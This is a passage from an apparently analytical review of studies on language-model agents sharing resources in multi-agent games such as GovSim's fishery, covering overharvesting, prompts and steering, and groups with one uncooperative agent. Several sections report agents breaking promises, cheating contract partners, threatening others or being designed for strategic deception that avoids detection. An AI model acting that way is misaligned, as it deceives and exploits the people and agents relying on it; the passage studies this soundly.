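The size of the catches also suggests misjudgement. In Curvo and colleagues' rerun, mentioned earlier, the first-month catches of exactly 20 tons came from GPT-4o-mini, and 20 tons is the lake's whole stock divided by five. An agent trying to take as much as it could would have asked for more. These agents apparently split the stock fairly but didn't account for its need to grow back. In a run with other models, however, a GPT-4o-mini agent explained its 20 tons as an attempt to get ahead. It said this only after another agent had complained, so the explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the number.

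Curvo and colleagues also inverted the fishery game while keeping its mathematical structure. Five housemates share a house that fills up with trash, and each has to spend its own time and resources removing some before the house becomes unlivable. Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini had all emptied the lake within two months, but all four kept the house livable for 12 months in every run. In some of these runs the agents discussed a rota, which they never did at the lake.

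Curvo and colleagues connect the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possible explanation is that the model tends to name large numbers, which would empty a lake but keep a house clean. Either way, a model that fails in the fishery may still be willing to make sacrifices for the group.

### The "if everyone" line

Piatti and colleagues tested whether better foresight would help by adding the optional sentence mentioned earlier to each agent's memory. In the fishery, agents read that the stock will be smaller next month "if everyone fishes more than F tons", where F is 10 when the lake is full. They call this universalization, after the idea in moral philosophy that one should judge an action by what would happen if everybody did it.

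Across 14 models, the sentence added about four months to the average survival time, leaving out two cases that were already at the maximum. It helped most in the fishery, where the average improvement was six months, compared with just under four on the pasture and about three on the river. The table gives average survival in months without and with the sentence for half of the models. (Piatti and colleagues label the GPT-4-turbo results "GPT-4", but the improvements they report match only the GPT-4-turbo baseline.)

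| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

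Curvo and colleagues found the same pattern in the fishery. With the sentence, the fishery lasted 12 months in every run for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models, up from one or two months. It lasted longer for Mistral-7B (6.7 months) and Qwen2.5-7B (7.7 months) too, but still collapsed in the first month for the two Llama-2 models.

The sentence could work by making the agents more moral, but it also gives them the sustainable catch, which they would otherwise have to work out. GPT-4o's results help separate the two explanations, because its groups were already preserving the lake. If the sentence had mainly made the agents more moral, they should have kept taking 6 tons or cut back further. Instead, the agents, which had been too cautious, fished almost up to the limit once they had it. Their average catch over the year rose from 71 tons to 117 in the original study, and from 71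 to 116 in the rerun.

Silverio et al. compared several kinds of prompt and also found that universalization helps, but they attribute most of the improvement to the numbers in the instructions, not to the principle. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. Van Erven et al. found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones handled implied limits better.

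Even so, missing knowledge can't be the whole problem, because some agents had the limit and did not act on it. Claude 3 Haiku had it in all three versions and still ruined the river in about two months. Llama-3-70B lasted all 12 months at the lake and on the river, but its pasture collapsed as fast as before. The pasture sentence is clumsier and may have confused the model, since it mentions both the flocks each shepherd takes and the hectares they eat.

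### Failing to coordinate

Agents that know the limit may still overfish if they expect the others to do so. But by the earlier calculation, a selfish agent with a discount factor of 0.95 should hold back even if it sees only a 7% chance that the others will hold back too. Distrust alone would therefore have to be extreme to make such a patient agent empty the lake, though a less patient one would need more confidence in the others' restraint.

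Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of discussion by removing it for the four models whose agents had survived in more than 10% of runs, and over-usage rose by 22%. With discussion, most conversations ended with a limit at or below the sustainable level, and GPT-4-turbo's agents often argued for taking less than the lake could sustain.

The researchers also had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' remarks into types. It classed 54% as negotiation (62% in the paper's introduction), 45% as sharing information or proposing solutions, and only 1% as excuses or punishment. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the remarks by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo 72% of the time. An agent that had caught too much usually avoided the subject and did not try to bargain for a larger share.

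This shows that discussion helps groups that are already fairly capable. It is much less relevant to the most common failure, in which agents empty the lake in the first month, before the first meeting. The result also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from trust and how much from shared knowledge, because a chat lets agents make promises and also lets one agent that has worked out the limit tell the other four.

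The "if everyone" sentence has the same ambiguity. It gives all five agents the same number, so they share a quota without negotiating. In self-play, identical agents with identical notes tend to choose the same catch anyway, so they can look well coordinated even if none of them reasoned about the others. A fairer test would give the number to only one agent and tell it that the others don't have it.

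### Preferring one's own payoff

A third possibility is that the agents understand the situation and care more about their own earnings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to separate selfishness from impatience and bad arithmetic by estimating preferences and errors together.

The agents play three short games, including a common-pool game, each against a single scripted partner. The prompt states the script's rule, for example that it always makes the same choice or copies the agent's last one, so the agent has little need to guess what its partner will do. In the common-pool game, which lasts one to five rounds, the agent puts between 0 and 10 units of effort into harvesting each round. The return on each unit falls as total effort rises, and the stock collapses permanently if the two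 players take too much.

The model assumes that an agent values an outcome at

U = [θₘ((1 − θₐ)X + θₐY) − θₑ|X − Y| + θₙE] / 10

where X is the agent's total earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment, which in the common-pool game is the change in the stock. The weight θₘ is for money, θₑ for avoiding inequality and θₙ for the environment. The altruism parameter θₐ divides the weight on money between the two players, so that 0 describes an agent that ignores the partner's earnings and 0.5 one that values both equally.

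The model also allows for five kinds of imperfect choice. An agent may discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, choose imprecisely between good and bad options, tend to repeat its last action, or occasionally pick at random. Abels and colleagues fitted the full model to the choices of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in 500 scenarios per game, 100 of which they ran ten times.

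Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an altruism parameter close to zero in every game. In the common-pool game, they also gave almost no weight to the environment. But in 15 questionnaire-style choice tasks, the same models had given about as much weight to the partner's money as to their own, and a high weight to the environment.

In the final round, when there was no future left to plan for, the agents still earned more for themselves than their answers in the choice tasks predicted, so poor long-range planning can't be the only reason for the difference. Asking agents to care about the environment also had a limited effect. Agents told to value only the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

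These results make it likely that uninstructed agents tend to favour their own payoff. However, Abels and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee a unique split between preferences and errors, and that they used only one wording of each game. An agent may also give less weight to a partner's earnings when it knows that the partner is a fixed rule.

Selfishness alone does not explain collapse, as the calculations for the lake showed. In Abels and colleagues' common-pool game, too, an agent can earn more by harvesting less, because heavy harvesting lowers the return on every unit of effort.

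If agents mostly pursue their own payoff but differ in how well they calculate it, better reasoning should help in some games and hurt in others, which fits the evidence so far. Training in reasoning improved results in GovSim, where agents gain more in the long run by showing restraint. But Li and Shirado found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that reasoning models cooperated less in a set of economic games that included a public goods game, where a player does better by keeping its money.

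### Making agents consider the future

The "if everyone" sentence gives agents a fact without changing their aims. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) did nearly the opposite in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*. They took a 12-item psychological questionnaire that measures how much people think about the later effects of their actions, and turned its statements into traits for the agents. None of the statements mentions a sustainable harvest. One of the long-term statements, in their wording, is that the agent is willing to sacrifice its immediate happiness or well-being for future outcomes.

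The main test is a game called Common Harvest. Two agents move between two patches that hold up to five apples each. In every time step, each patch may grow one new apple, with a probability equal to the number of apples left divided by five, so a patch with four apples has an 80% chance and a patch with one has a 20% chance. An agent can move, wait or collect an apple worth 5 points. The game ends after 50 steps, or earlier if both patches are empty.

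Agents whose only motivation was to earn as much as possible stripped the patches early and earned little. Agents given the short-term statements were even greedier. Those given the long-term statements waited for apples to regrow or went to check the other patch, and the apples lasted longer. In groups of nine, the total reward tended to rise with the number of long-term agents.

Nguyen and colleagues also produced the trait by changing the model's activations instead of its prompt. They recorded the activations while the model processed the long-term and short-term statements, and found the main direction in which the two sets of activations differed. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the agent played. They compared a direction based on the questionnaire with one based on a single pair of sentences about preferring long-term or short-term benefits, using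 versions of the three GovSim scenarios run on Llama-3-70B.

| Scenario | Total harvest, questionnaire | Total harvest, simple pair | Rounds to depletion, questionnaire | Rounds to depletion, simple pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 289 | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| Pasture | 368 | 111 | 9 | 2 |
| Pollution | 302 | 108 | 10 | 2 |

A group that empties a full GovSim lake in the first month harvests 100 units, so the simple pair barely helped. The questionnaire direction roughly tripled the harvest, but the resource still ran out.

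This method seems to change what the agents want more than what they know, and its side effects support that reading. Strengthening the added direction in Common Harvest made the apples last longer, but beyond a certain point the agents earned less because they left apples on the tree when it was safe to pick them. The "if everyone" sentence had the opposite effect on GPT-4o, leading it to catch more. An agent that values the future but doesn't know the limit can be too cautious, and telling it the limit corrects that.

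Nguyen and colleagues' prompts also contained practical reminders meant to prevent invalid moves, help the agents remember earlier events and discourage uncoordinated actions that could do irreversible damage. For agents with the long-term statements, these reminders raised the total reward by about 31 points with Llama and 44 with Qwen, or six to nine extra apples. For agents whose only aim was to earn as much as possible, the total rose by 8 points with Llama and fell by 1 with Qwen.

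## What makes an agent egoistic, and when taking more is exploitation

An agent is egoistic if it aims to maximize its own total reward, regardless of how much it takes. Exploitation is an outcome in the group, in which one agent takes more than an equal share at the expense of others who hold back. Either can occur without the other. An egoist that takes 10 tons a month because that maximizes its reward exploits nobody. A well-meaning agent can exploit the others by accident if it misreads the rules and takes 20 tons while they take 10. If all five agents take 20 tons, they ruin the lake, but this isn't exploitation because none of them is holding back.

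Prompts meant to produce a selfish agent often add other traits. Piatti and colleagues describe the greedy newcomer in one of their experiments as an agent that maximises its own profit and is indifferent to the welfare of others. But its prompt also instructs it to be willing to break rules and not to care whether the lake has any fish in the future, so the newcomer is impatient as well as selfish. The ordinary GovSim fisherman, whose goal is his own long-run income, is closer to a pure egoist.

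The greedy agent in *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. Its instructions are to ignore sustainability and use up the resource as fast as possible. In one sample plan, it takes 25 units a turn until nothing is left, for an expected total of 145. With four members in each group, an equal share of the sustainable harvest would be 12.5 units a month, or 150 over the year, so an egoist that compared the two totals would reject the greedy plan.

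### Other reasons for taking too much

Several motives can lead to the same large catch. They differ in what would make the agent stop.

| Reason for overharvesting | What would make the agent stop |
|---|---|
| Egoism: only its own total counts | Restraint that brings it more in the long run |
| Impatience: later catches count for little | A much faster return on the fish it leaves |
| Error: it misjudges regrowth or the limit | The correct figure |
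| Spite: it values the others' losses | Higher income alone may not be enough |
| Retaliation: it answers someone else's excess | The other agent going back to its share |
| Fear: it expects the others to empty the lake | A credible assurance that they won't |

Patience affects spiteful and egoistic agents differently, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose, as before, that an agent values each ton another agent catches at w tons of its own. For a spiteful agent, w is negative. At w = −1/4, the 40 tons that the others catch each month cancel the value of its own 10, so a healthy lake is worth nothing to it. It prefers to empty the lake no matter how patient it is, whereas a sufficiently patient egoist conserves.

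Kulshreshtha and colleagues class punishment as an uncooperative behaviour and attribute it to spite, but their sample punisher is a cautious cooperator until another agent exceeds the limit of 8 units a turn. It takes only 6 to 8 units a turn before that, and asks for 40 in every later turn.

An agent that retaliates against defectors may also be selfish, so its retaliation does not show that it would otherwise cooperate. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents as customers and suppliers who agree on a contract and then decide whether to honour it. When a partner defected, the agents defected in return in at least 89.5% of games. They also cheated partners who had done nothing wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the goods.

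### Hard cases

A patient egoist and an agent that cares about the others can fish identically for a year. Telling the agents which month is the last doesn't distinguish the two well. If the other four take 10 tons each that month, the remaining 60 tons would otherwise go unused, so taking them doesn't harm the others. How the agent responds when the others cut back is more informative. An egoist takes the fish they leave, while an agent that wants equal shares does not.

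The opposite case is an agent that means well but miscounts. The GPT-4o-mini agents that each took a fifth of the whole stock divided it fairly but destroyed the lake. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) looked for this difference in agents' private reasoning, in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others. Explicit talk of withholding or leverage appeared in 39.3% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3, but in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1-mini also had almost none (0.3%), but did badly because it was not competent enough at the task.

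What an agent writes is weak evidence of its motive, so *Social Priors* (2026), which includes a fishery game, codes the private text separately from the catch. One code covers plans to mislead other agents, and another covers catches that the agent presents as fair or sustainable. The study treats the second code as a description of the text, not as proof that the model means it. It found no clear division between deceptive agents and greedy but honest ones.

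Broken promises are also ambiguous evidence of egoism. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) sorts them by whether they benefit the agent and whether they help or harm the group. Most of them benefited the agent, but when breaking a promise would help the group and leave the agent worse off, agents broke it 27.7% of the time on average. In the study's commons game, agents announced catches that would have sustained the lake's fish stock, then exceeded the catch limit.

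An agent that overfishes because it fears the others will is the hardest to classify. If the other four are going to empty the lake this month, joining in raises the agent's catch from about 10 tons to 20 and lowers the others' combined catch by the same amount. Any agent that values its own ton even slightly more than someone else's will join in, even if it cares a good deal about the others. Kulshreshtha and colleagues call this "panic buying". A binding cap on everyone else's catch would remove the fear. An agent that still empties the lake under the cap was impatient, spiteful or mistaken, but one that stops could be a patient egoist or a considerate agent.

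### One over-harvester among four

The amount of damage an agent does is also weak evidence of its motive, because in this game a tiny excess is enough to destroy the lake. Suppose four agents take 10 tons every month whatever happens, and the fifth takes more. The totals in the table include each agent's approximate share of what is left in the final month.

| Fifth agent's catch per month | Stock at the start of each month | Month the lake is emptied | Fifth agent's total | Total for each of the others |
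|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 throughout | never | 120 | 120 |
| 11 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | 6 | 63 | 58 |
| 20 | 100, 80, 40 | 3 | 48 | 28 |
| 30 | 100, 60 | 2 | 50 | 20 |
| 60 | 100 | 1 | 60 | 10 |

As in the earlier example, the shortfall from a full lake doubles each month, along with any new excess. If the shortfall is D and the group takes e tons more than 50, the next shortfall is 2D + 2e. After k months it is

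2e(2ᵏ − 1),

which for e = 1 gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. Because the growth is exponential, moderation buys very little time. Halving the excess from 20 tons to 10 delays the collapse by one month, and halving it again to 5 delays it by one more.

A group that harvests exactly at the threshold has no margin for error. Suppose the fifth agent takes 11 tons in the first month, and everybody takes exactly 10 from then on. The stock at the start of each month is then 100, 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the lake is empty in month 7. The group could restore the stock to 100 tons by catching 2 tons less in total in month 2, but by month 6 it would have to catch 32 tons less.

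A slightly lower quota leaves room for some overfishing. If the agents agree on 9 tons a month instead of 10, each catches a tenth less, or 108 tons over the year, but one agent can then take up to 14 tons every month without shrinking the stock. The stock can also recover from a single catch of 18 tons. It falls to 92, then returns to 94, 98 and 100 over the next three months if every agent takes 9. Below 90 tons, five catches of 9 are more than half of the stock, so it keeps shrinking.

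If the quota is instead a tenth of the current stock, the lake stays at the lower level that a single excess leaves it at.

### How the others can react

With fixed quotas, every over-harvester in the table ends with far less than the 120 tons it would have harvested by showing restraint. An agent gains from overharvesting over a long run only if the others harvest less to compensate. The next table compares the other agents' options when an egoist takes 30 tons a month.

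| What the other four do | Lake lasts | Egoist's total | Total for each of the others | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold: keep taking 10 | into month 2 | 50 | 20 | 22% | 0.82 |
| Compensate: take 5 from the start | all 12 months | 360 | 60 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Retaliate: ask for 30 from month 2 | into month 2 | 42 | 22 | 22% | 0.88 |

If one agent takes 30 tons, triple its share, and the other four compensate by taking 5 tons each, half their share, the group catches 50 tons, exactly the threshold. The run still gets the maximum score for survival and efficiency, so survival can't be used to measure cooperation.

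Equality alone is misleading in the other direction. It is lowest when the others compensate, yet everyone then catches more than in either of the other two rows. If the egoist won't change, the four others do better as a group by compensating, since each gets 60 tons instead of 20, and this is why exploitation can last.

The others have to compensate early. If they keep their catches unchanged in month 1, the lake starts month 2 with only 60 tons, which can sustain a total catch of 30. The egoist takes all 30, so the others would have to stop fishing just to keep the stock at 60.

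The arrangement also makes the exploited agents more likely than the egoist to break it. By the earlier method, an agent that gets 5 tons a month needs a discount factor of at least 10/11, or 0.91, to prefer keeping that income to taking the 55 tons that the others leave in a full lake. The threshold is 0.83 under equal shares. For the egoist it is only 0.625, because the egoist has three times as much future income to lose as it would under equal shares.

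Retaliation usually makes the lake collapse sooner. If one agent takes 20 tons a month and the other four keep taking 10 each, the lake lasts until month 3. If the four also take 20 each from month 2, the lake collapses that month and everyone ends up with less. If the egoist takes 30, the lake collapses in month 2 anyway, so retaliation only divides the remaining fish more evenly. Retaliation benefits the group substantially only if it makes the egoist take less, or if the threat of it prevents the egoist from overharvesting in the first place.

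### What models do when co-players don't contribute

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how models react to fixed partners in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. Everyone sees what each player contributed. If the pool reaches 120, an average of 20 per player, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability p.

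A player keeps 20 units for certain if it contributes its fair share and the group succeeds, and 40 × (1 − p) units on average if it contributes nothing and the group fails. For players who care only about the average, reaching the target is worthwhile if p is above 1/2. The researchers ran 3,950 games with one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

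One of their prompts produces something close to a pure egoist by telling the agent that only its own final cash matters, without asking it to be greedy or shortsighted. In self-play at p = 0, where contributing helps nobody, this prompt cut Claude's average contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. At p = 0.9, where contributing was in the agent's own interest, Claude, Gemini and GPT all still contributed about 20.

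Not all the models calculated their payoffs carefully. At p = 0.1, where paying the fair share lowers the average payoff, GPT paid only 7.7 units, but Claude and Gemini still paid about 20. A very risk-averse agent could also pay that much. Grok paid over 36 units at all three risk levels tested, even at p = 0.

For the tests with fixed partners, Huynh and colleagues returned to their basic prompt, which says that the group "must" reach the target and doesn't state the player's own goal. They had one model play with five scripted players who all followed the same rule. They showed the model its partners' past payments but didn't tell it that the partners were scripted. The table gives the model's average total payment over 50 games of each kind, pooled over five risk levels, and how much of it the model paid after the outcome was settled.

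| Model | Partners always pay 0 | Of this, after the target was out of reach | Partners always pay 2 | Partners always pay 4 | Of this, after the target was met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

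A self-interested player that knew its partners always pay 0, or always pay 4, would pay nothing. In every one of these 500 games, the model paid something. Some early payments are reasonable, because the model first has to find out how its partners play. Payments made after the outcome is settled are wasted, whatever the model believes about its partners.

Claude, Gemini and GPT cut their payments sharply beside partners who paid nothing. This could equally be retaliation or giving up on a target they could no longer reach, since both would produce the same payments. Qwen paid more beside non-payers than beside partners who paid their share, but it kept paying even when no amount could have reached the target, so it was not effectively covering for the others. Grok's total hardly depended on its partners. It opened with a payment of 4 in about half of its games and then mostly repeated its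 first move.

Games that mix two models more closely resemble the case where a single agent falls short. Six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 comparable self-play games. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, and the Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, so there was no surplus to cover the shortfall. Groups of one Qwen agent and five Claude agents, which tend to contribute a little over 20 each, succeeded in all 30 games. The small surplus protects these groups from one agent's shortfall, much as a quota of 9 protects the lake.

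Qwen's missing payment looks like free-riding but probably isn't calculated. In self-play, nearly all of its agents skipped the last round's payment, and they reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. They skipped it as often when it was needed as when the others' fair shares were enough without it.

Models also paid less when their partners were generous. When grouped with five Grok agents, GPT paid 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1. Gemini and Claude mostly stopped paying once the pool was full, when more money would have helped nobody. GPT paid less from early on, while the pool was still short of money, which is closer to free-riding on the others' contributions.

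These results show that a model's cooperation with copies of itself doesn't predict what it will do with other partners, but we can't use them to predict how often models would hold, compensate or retaliate at a lake. In the collective-risk game, a missing payment of 2 can be replaced with 2 in any later round, whereas the amount needed to repair the lake doubles every month. A shortfall in the last round can also ruin the pool, while an excess catch in the last month does no harm to later catches. Players in the collective-risk game know that there are ten rounds and cannot talk to each other. They also have to add up the pool themselves, so some of the wasted payments may be arithmetic errors.

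## One egoist in a cooperative group

A norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group follow and expect each other to follow, such as a limit of 10 tons a month each. Norm robustness is how well the rule holds, stays fair and recovers when a member breaks it. Survival alone is a poor measure of robustness, because a group can survive by compensating for the offender. We can learn more by asking four separate questions about each experiment.

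| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does the resource survive? | Survival time and survival rate |
| Does sharing stay fair? | The offender's share of the total harvest, compared with an equal share |
| Does the offender change? | Its harvests before and after the others respond |
| Does the group recover? | Whether the stock and everyone's harvests return to their earlier levels |

Most studies report equality rather than the offender's share of the total harvest, but we can calculate that share if the other members all harvest the same amount. In a group of n agents where the offender's share is s, equality is 1 + 1/n − s. With five agents, an equality of 0.86 means that the offender took about 34%, and 0.43 means about 77%.

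### The greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues had four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months, which gave them time to settle on a limit, before the greedy newcomer described earlier joined them. The original four were prompted to care about their village and its people, an instruction that the ordinary GovSim prompt doesn't include. The table compares these groups with ordinary groups of five GPT-4o agents, with five runs per version for both kinds of group.

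| Version | Runs reaching month 12 | Survival time (months) | Equality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 → 5 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 98.0 → 85.8 |
| Pasture | 1 → 0 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 94.7 → 86.7 |
| Pollution | 2 → 0 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 90.5 → 42.7 |
| All | 8 → 5 | 9.3 → 6.6 | 94.4 → 71.7 |

Across the three versions, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and the average total gain from 66.0 to 34.8. (An earlier version of the paper gave equality with the newcomer as 31.26, which is in fact the average efficiency.)

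Eight of 15 runs survived without the newcomer, and five of 15 survived with it. With samples this small, a gap at least this large would appear about 46% of the time even if the newcomer made no difference, according to Fisher's exact test.

The drop in survival also comes entirely from the pasture and the river, where the original four agents may have had no working norm for the newcomer to break. Groups on the river survived an average of 3.4 months, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The only sets of five whole numbers that fit those figures are (4, 4, 4, 3, 2) and (5, 3, 3, 3, 3). In both cases, at least two of the five groups had ruined their river by the end of month 3, before the newcomer made its first decision.

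The fall in total gain is probably not a fair comparison either, because the newcomer figures apparently leave out the first three months, while the baseline figures cover the whole run. Five agents can't destroy a full pasture of 100 hectares without using at least 95 of them, or 19 each, but the average gain in the pasture runs was only 11.5 per agent. If the first three months are missing, the pasture had on average less than 63 hectares of grass left when the newcomer arrived, so the original four had already been overgrazing it.

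The fishery is the better test because the resource lasted 12 months in all five runs. The catch was shared less equally, and if the newcomer accounts for all of the inequality, it took about a third of the catch, or twice as much as each of the others.

The groups may have caught more fish with the newcomer than without it. Their average gain was 81.0 tons, compared with 71.4 for ordinary GPT-4o groups, which fished too cautiously. However, the paper's table for the fishery uses GPT-4-turbo's baseline of 108.8 tons, so there is some doubt about which model played these runs. Still, a greedier member can help a group that takes too little. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, groups of smaller models often lasted longer when every agent started out selfish, while altruistic groups sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

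Piatti and colleagues also show how a newcomer can change its behavior. In one fishery conversation, the mayor has just reported a total catch of 80 tons, half of it by the newcomer, Luke. John, one of the original four agents, expresses concern about the lake and asks Luke to consider fishing less. Luke replies that it was pursuing immediate returns without fully considering the effect on the group, and suggests a meeting to agree on a sustainable plan. The researchers also plot a run in which the newcomer starts with a large catch and then cuts back as it talks with the others.

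Luke's change of heart alone could not have saved the lake. The group had left 20 tons, which doubled to 40. Even if Luke had caught nothing, the other four would have emptied the lake by taking their usual 10 tons each. The whole group could take only 20 tons to keep the stock at 40, so the original members also had to fish less because of an excess they had not caused.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from persuasion. The newcomer was told not to care about future fish, but its prompt also contained the usual GovSim goal of earning as much as possible in the long run, so the others could appeal to its own interest. The newcomer could also see that the stock had fallen by more than half. Piatti and colleagues did not run the newcomer experiment without the chat, which would have helped separate the two effects.

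They also report no control run with a friendly newcomer, though any fifth member would make the old quota too large. Suppose four agents have each been taking 12 tons a month, for a total slightly below the threshold of 50. If a well-meaning newcomer copies them, the total rises to 60 tons, the stock after regrowth falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the lake is empty in the third month. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the damage came from the egoist's greed and how much from the difficulty of resetting the quotas.

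### An offender that keeps to a plan

Kulshreshtha and colleagues made one agent uncooperative from the start. Before each run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five possible plans for this agent and rejected any that broke the rules of the game or didn't fit the intended behaviour. It then chose the plan that scored highest on payoff, persuasiveness, fit with the behaviour and difficulty of detection. After every round, it revised the rest of the plan based on what had happened but kept the basic tactic.

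The researchers tested six behaviours. The table orders them by how long the fishery lasted when all agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | How long the fishery lasted |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Takes a lot early, so that the others must adapt | Shortest |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share throughout | Shortest |
| Threat | Warns that it will ruin the resource if the others resist | Intermediate |
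| Panic buying | Takes a lot because it expects the others to do so | Intermediate |
| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises it doesn't intend to keep | Longer |
| Punishment | Takes a lot once another agent exceeds a limit | Longest |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute the last result to the punisher harming the lake only after someone else has broken the rule. However, the rule may have been too strict. The sample punisher described earlier had a limit of 8 units a turn, while agents in the cooperative GPT-4.1-mini groups averaged at least 10, so ordinary, sustainable fishing would have triggered this punisher.

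The next table compares fully cooperative groups with groups that contained one uncooperative agent, averaged over all six behaviours.

| Model | Survival rate | Survival time (rounds) | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% → 20% | 12.0 → 6.0 | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 0% | 12.0 → 5.2 | 0% → 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% → 0% | 10.0 → 3.5 | 8% → 63% |
| Mistral Large | 33% → 20% | 6.7 → 4.6 | 24% → 31% |
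| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% → 0% | 8.0 → 2.0 | 34% → 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% → 0% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 43% → 80% |

According to the paper's summary, cooperative agents had a 100% survival rate and no over-usage, but this is true only of the two GPT models. The Mistral-7B groups destroyed the lake in the first round with or without an uncooperative agent, so they had no cooperative norm to test. The uncooperative agent didn't always cause a collapse. Groups of GPT-5-mini and groups of Mistral Large each survived in 20% of runs, though the averages don't show which of its behaviours they survived.

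The result is still strong for the two GPT models. Their groups managed the lake perfectly without an egoist, and adding one cut their survival time by half or more.

The offender probably gained little. Its total in the GPT groups was about 100 to 120 units, by a rough estimate from the average gain and inequality, while each member of a cooperative group collected 120. The range is wide partly because the group size is unclear. The paper describes groups of four, but Mistral-7B's agents averaged 20 units each when they emptied a 100-unit lake in one round, which fits five agents better.

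These offenders could not really reform, because Kulshreshtha and colleagues gave them new instructions every round after noticing that other agents' interventions could make an offender deviate from its plan. In their tests, the new instructions and the other planning steps made the offender more destructive. A composite "system health" score fell to 51% of the baseline with a single unchecked plan, to 23% when the software chose the best of several valid plans, and to 16% when it also updated the plan every round. The published scores don't match the paper's formula for them, so only their order is informative.

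### Stronger and weaker models together

An agent that takes too much by mistake should be easier to change. Curvo and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes and tends to take 20 tons in the first round, in groups with DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4-turbo. Both of those models preserve the lake in self-play.

| Group | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Equality (%) | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
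| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12.0 | 97.9 | 6% |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 6.3 | 84.7 | 40% |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 | 68.6 | 60% |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.3 | 81.1 | 83% |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 3.7 | 91.9 | 69% |

When GPT-4o-mini was the only agent that overfished, it cut its catch after the first discussion, whether the other four agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4-turbo. In one example, a DeepSeek agent points out the large catch and proposes a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent admits that everyone would suffer if they all fished like that, and agrees to 10 tons if the others do the same.

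The GPT-4-turbo groups collapsed even though GPT-4o-mini had changed its behavior, possibly because the limit they agreed on was no longer low enough. For example, if the four stronger agents take 10 tons each in month 1 and GPT-4o-mini takes 20, the lake starts month 2 with 80 tons and can sustain a total catch of only 40. If all five then take the agreed 10 tons each month, the stock falls to 60 and then 20, and the lake is empty in month 4. That is close to the average survival time of 3.7 months.

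The DeepSeek groups recovered because their stronger members took less when the fish stock had to recover, but they seem to have lost more of their catch than necessary. If the group had caught 30 tons in month 2, the lake would have been full again, and the agents could have averaged 118 tons each over the year instead of 96. Either they stayed too cautious or some of them overfished again later.

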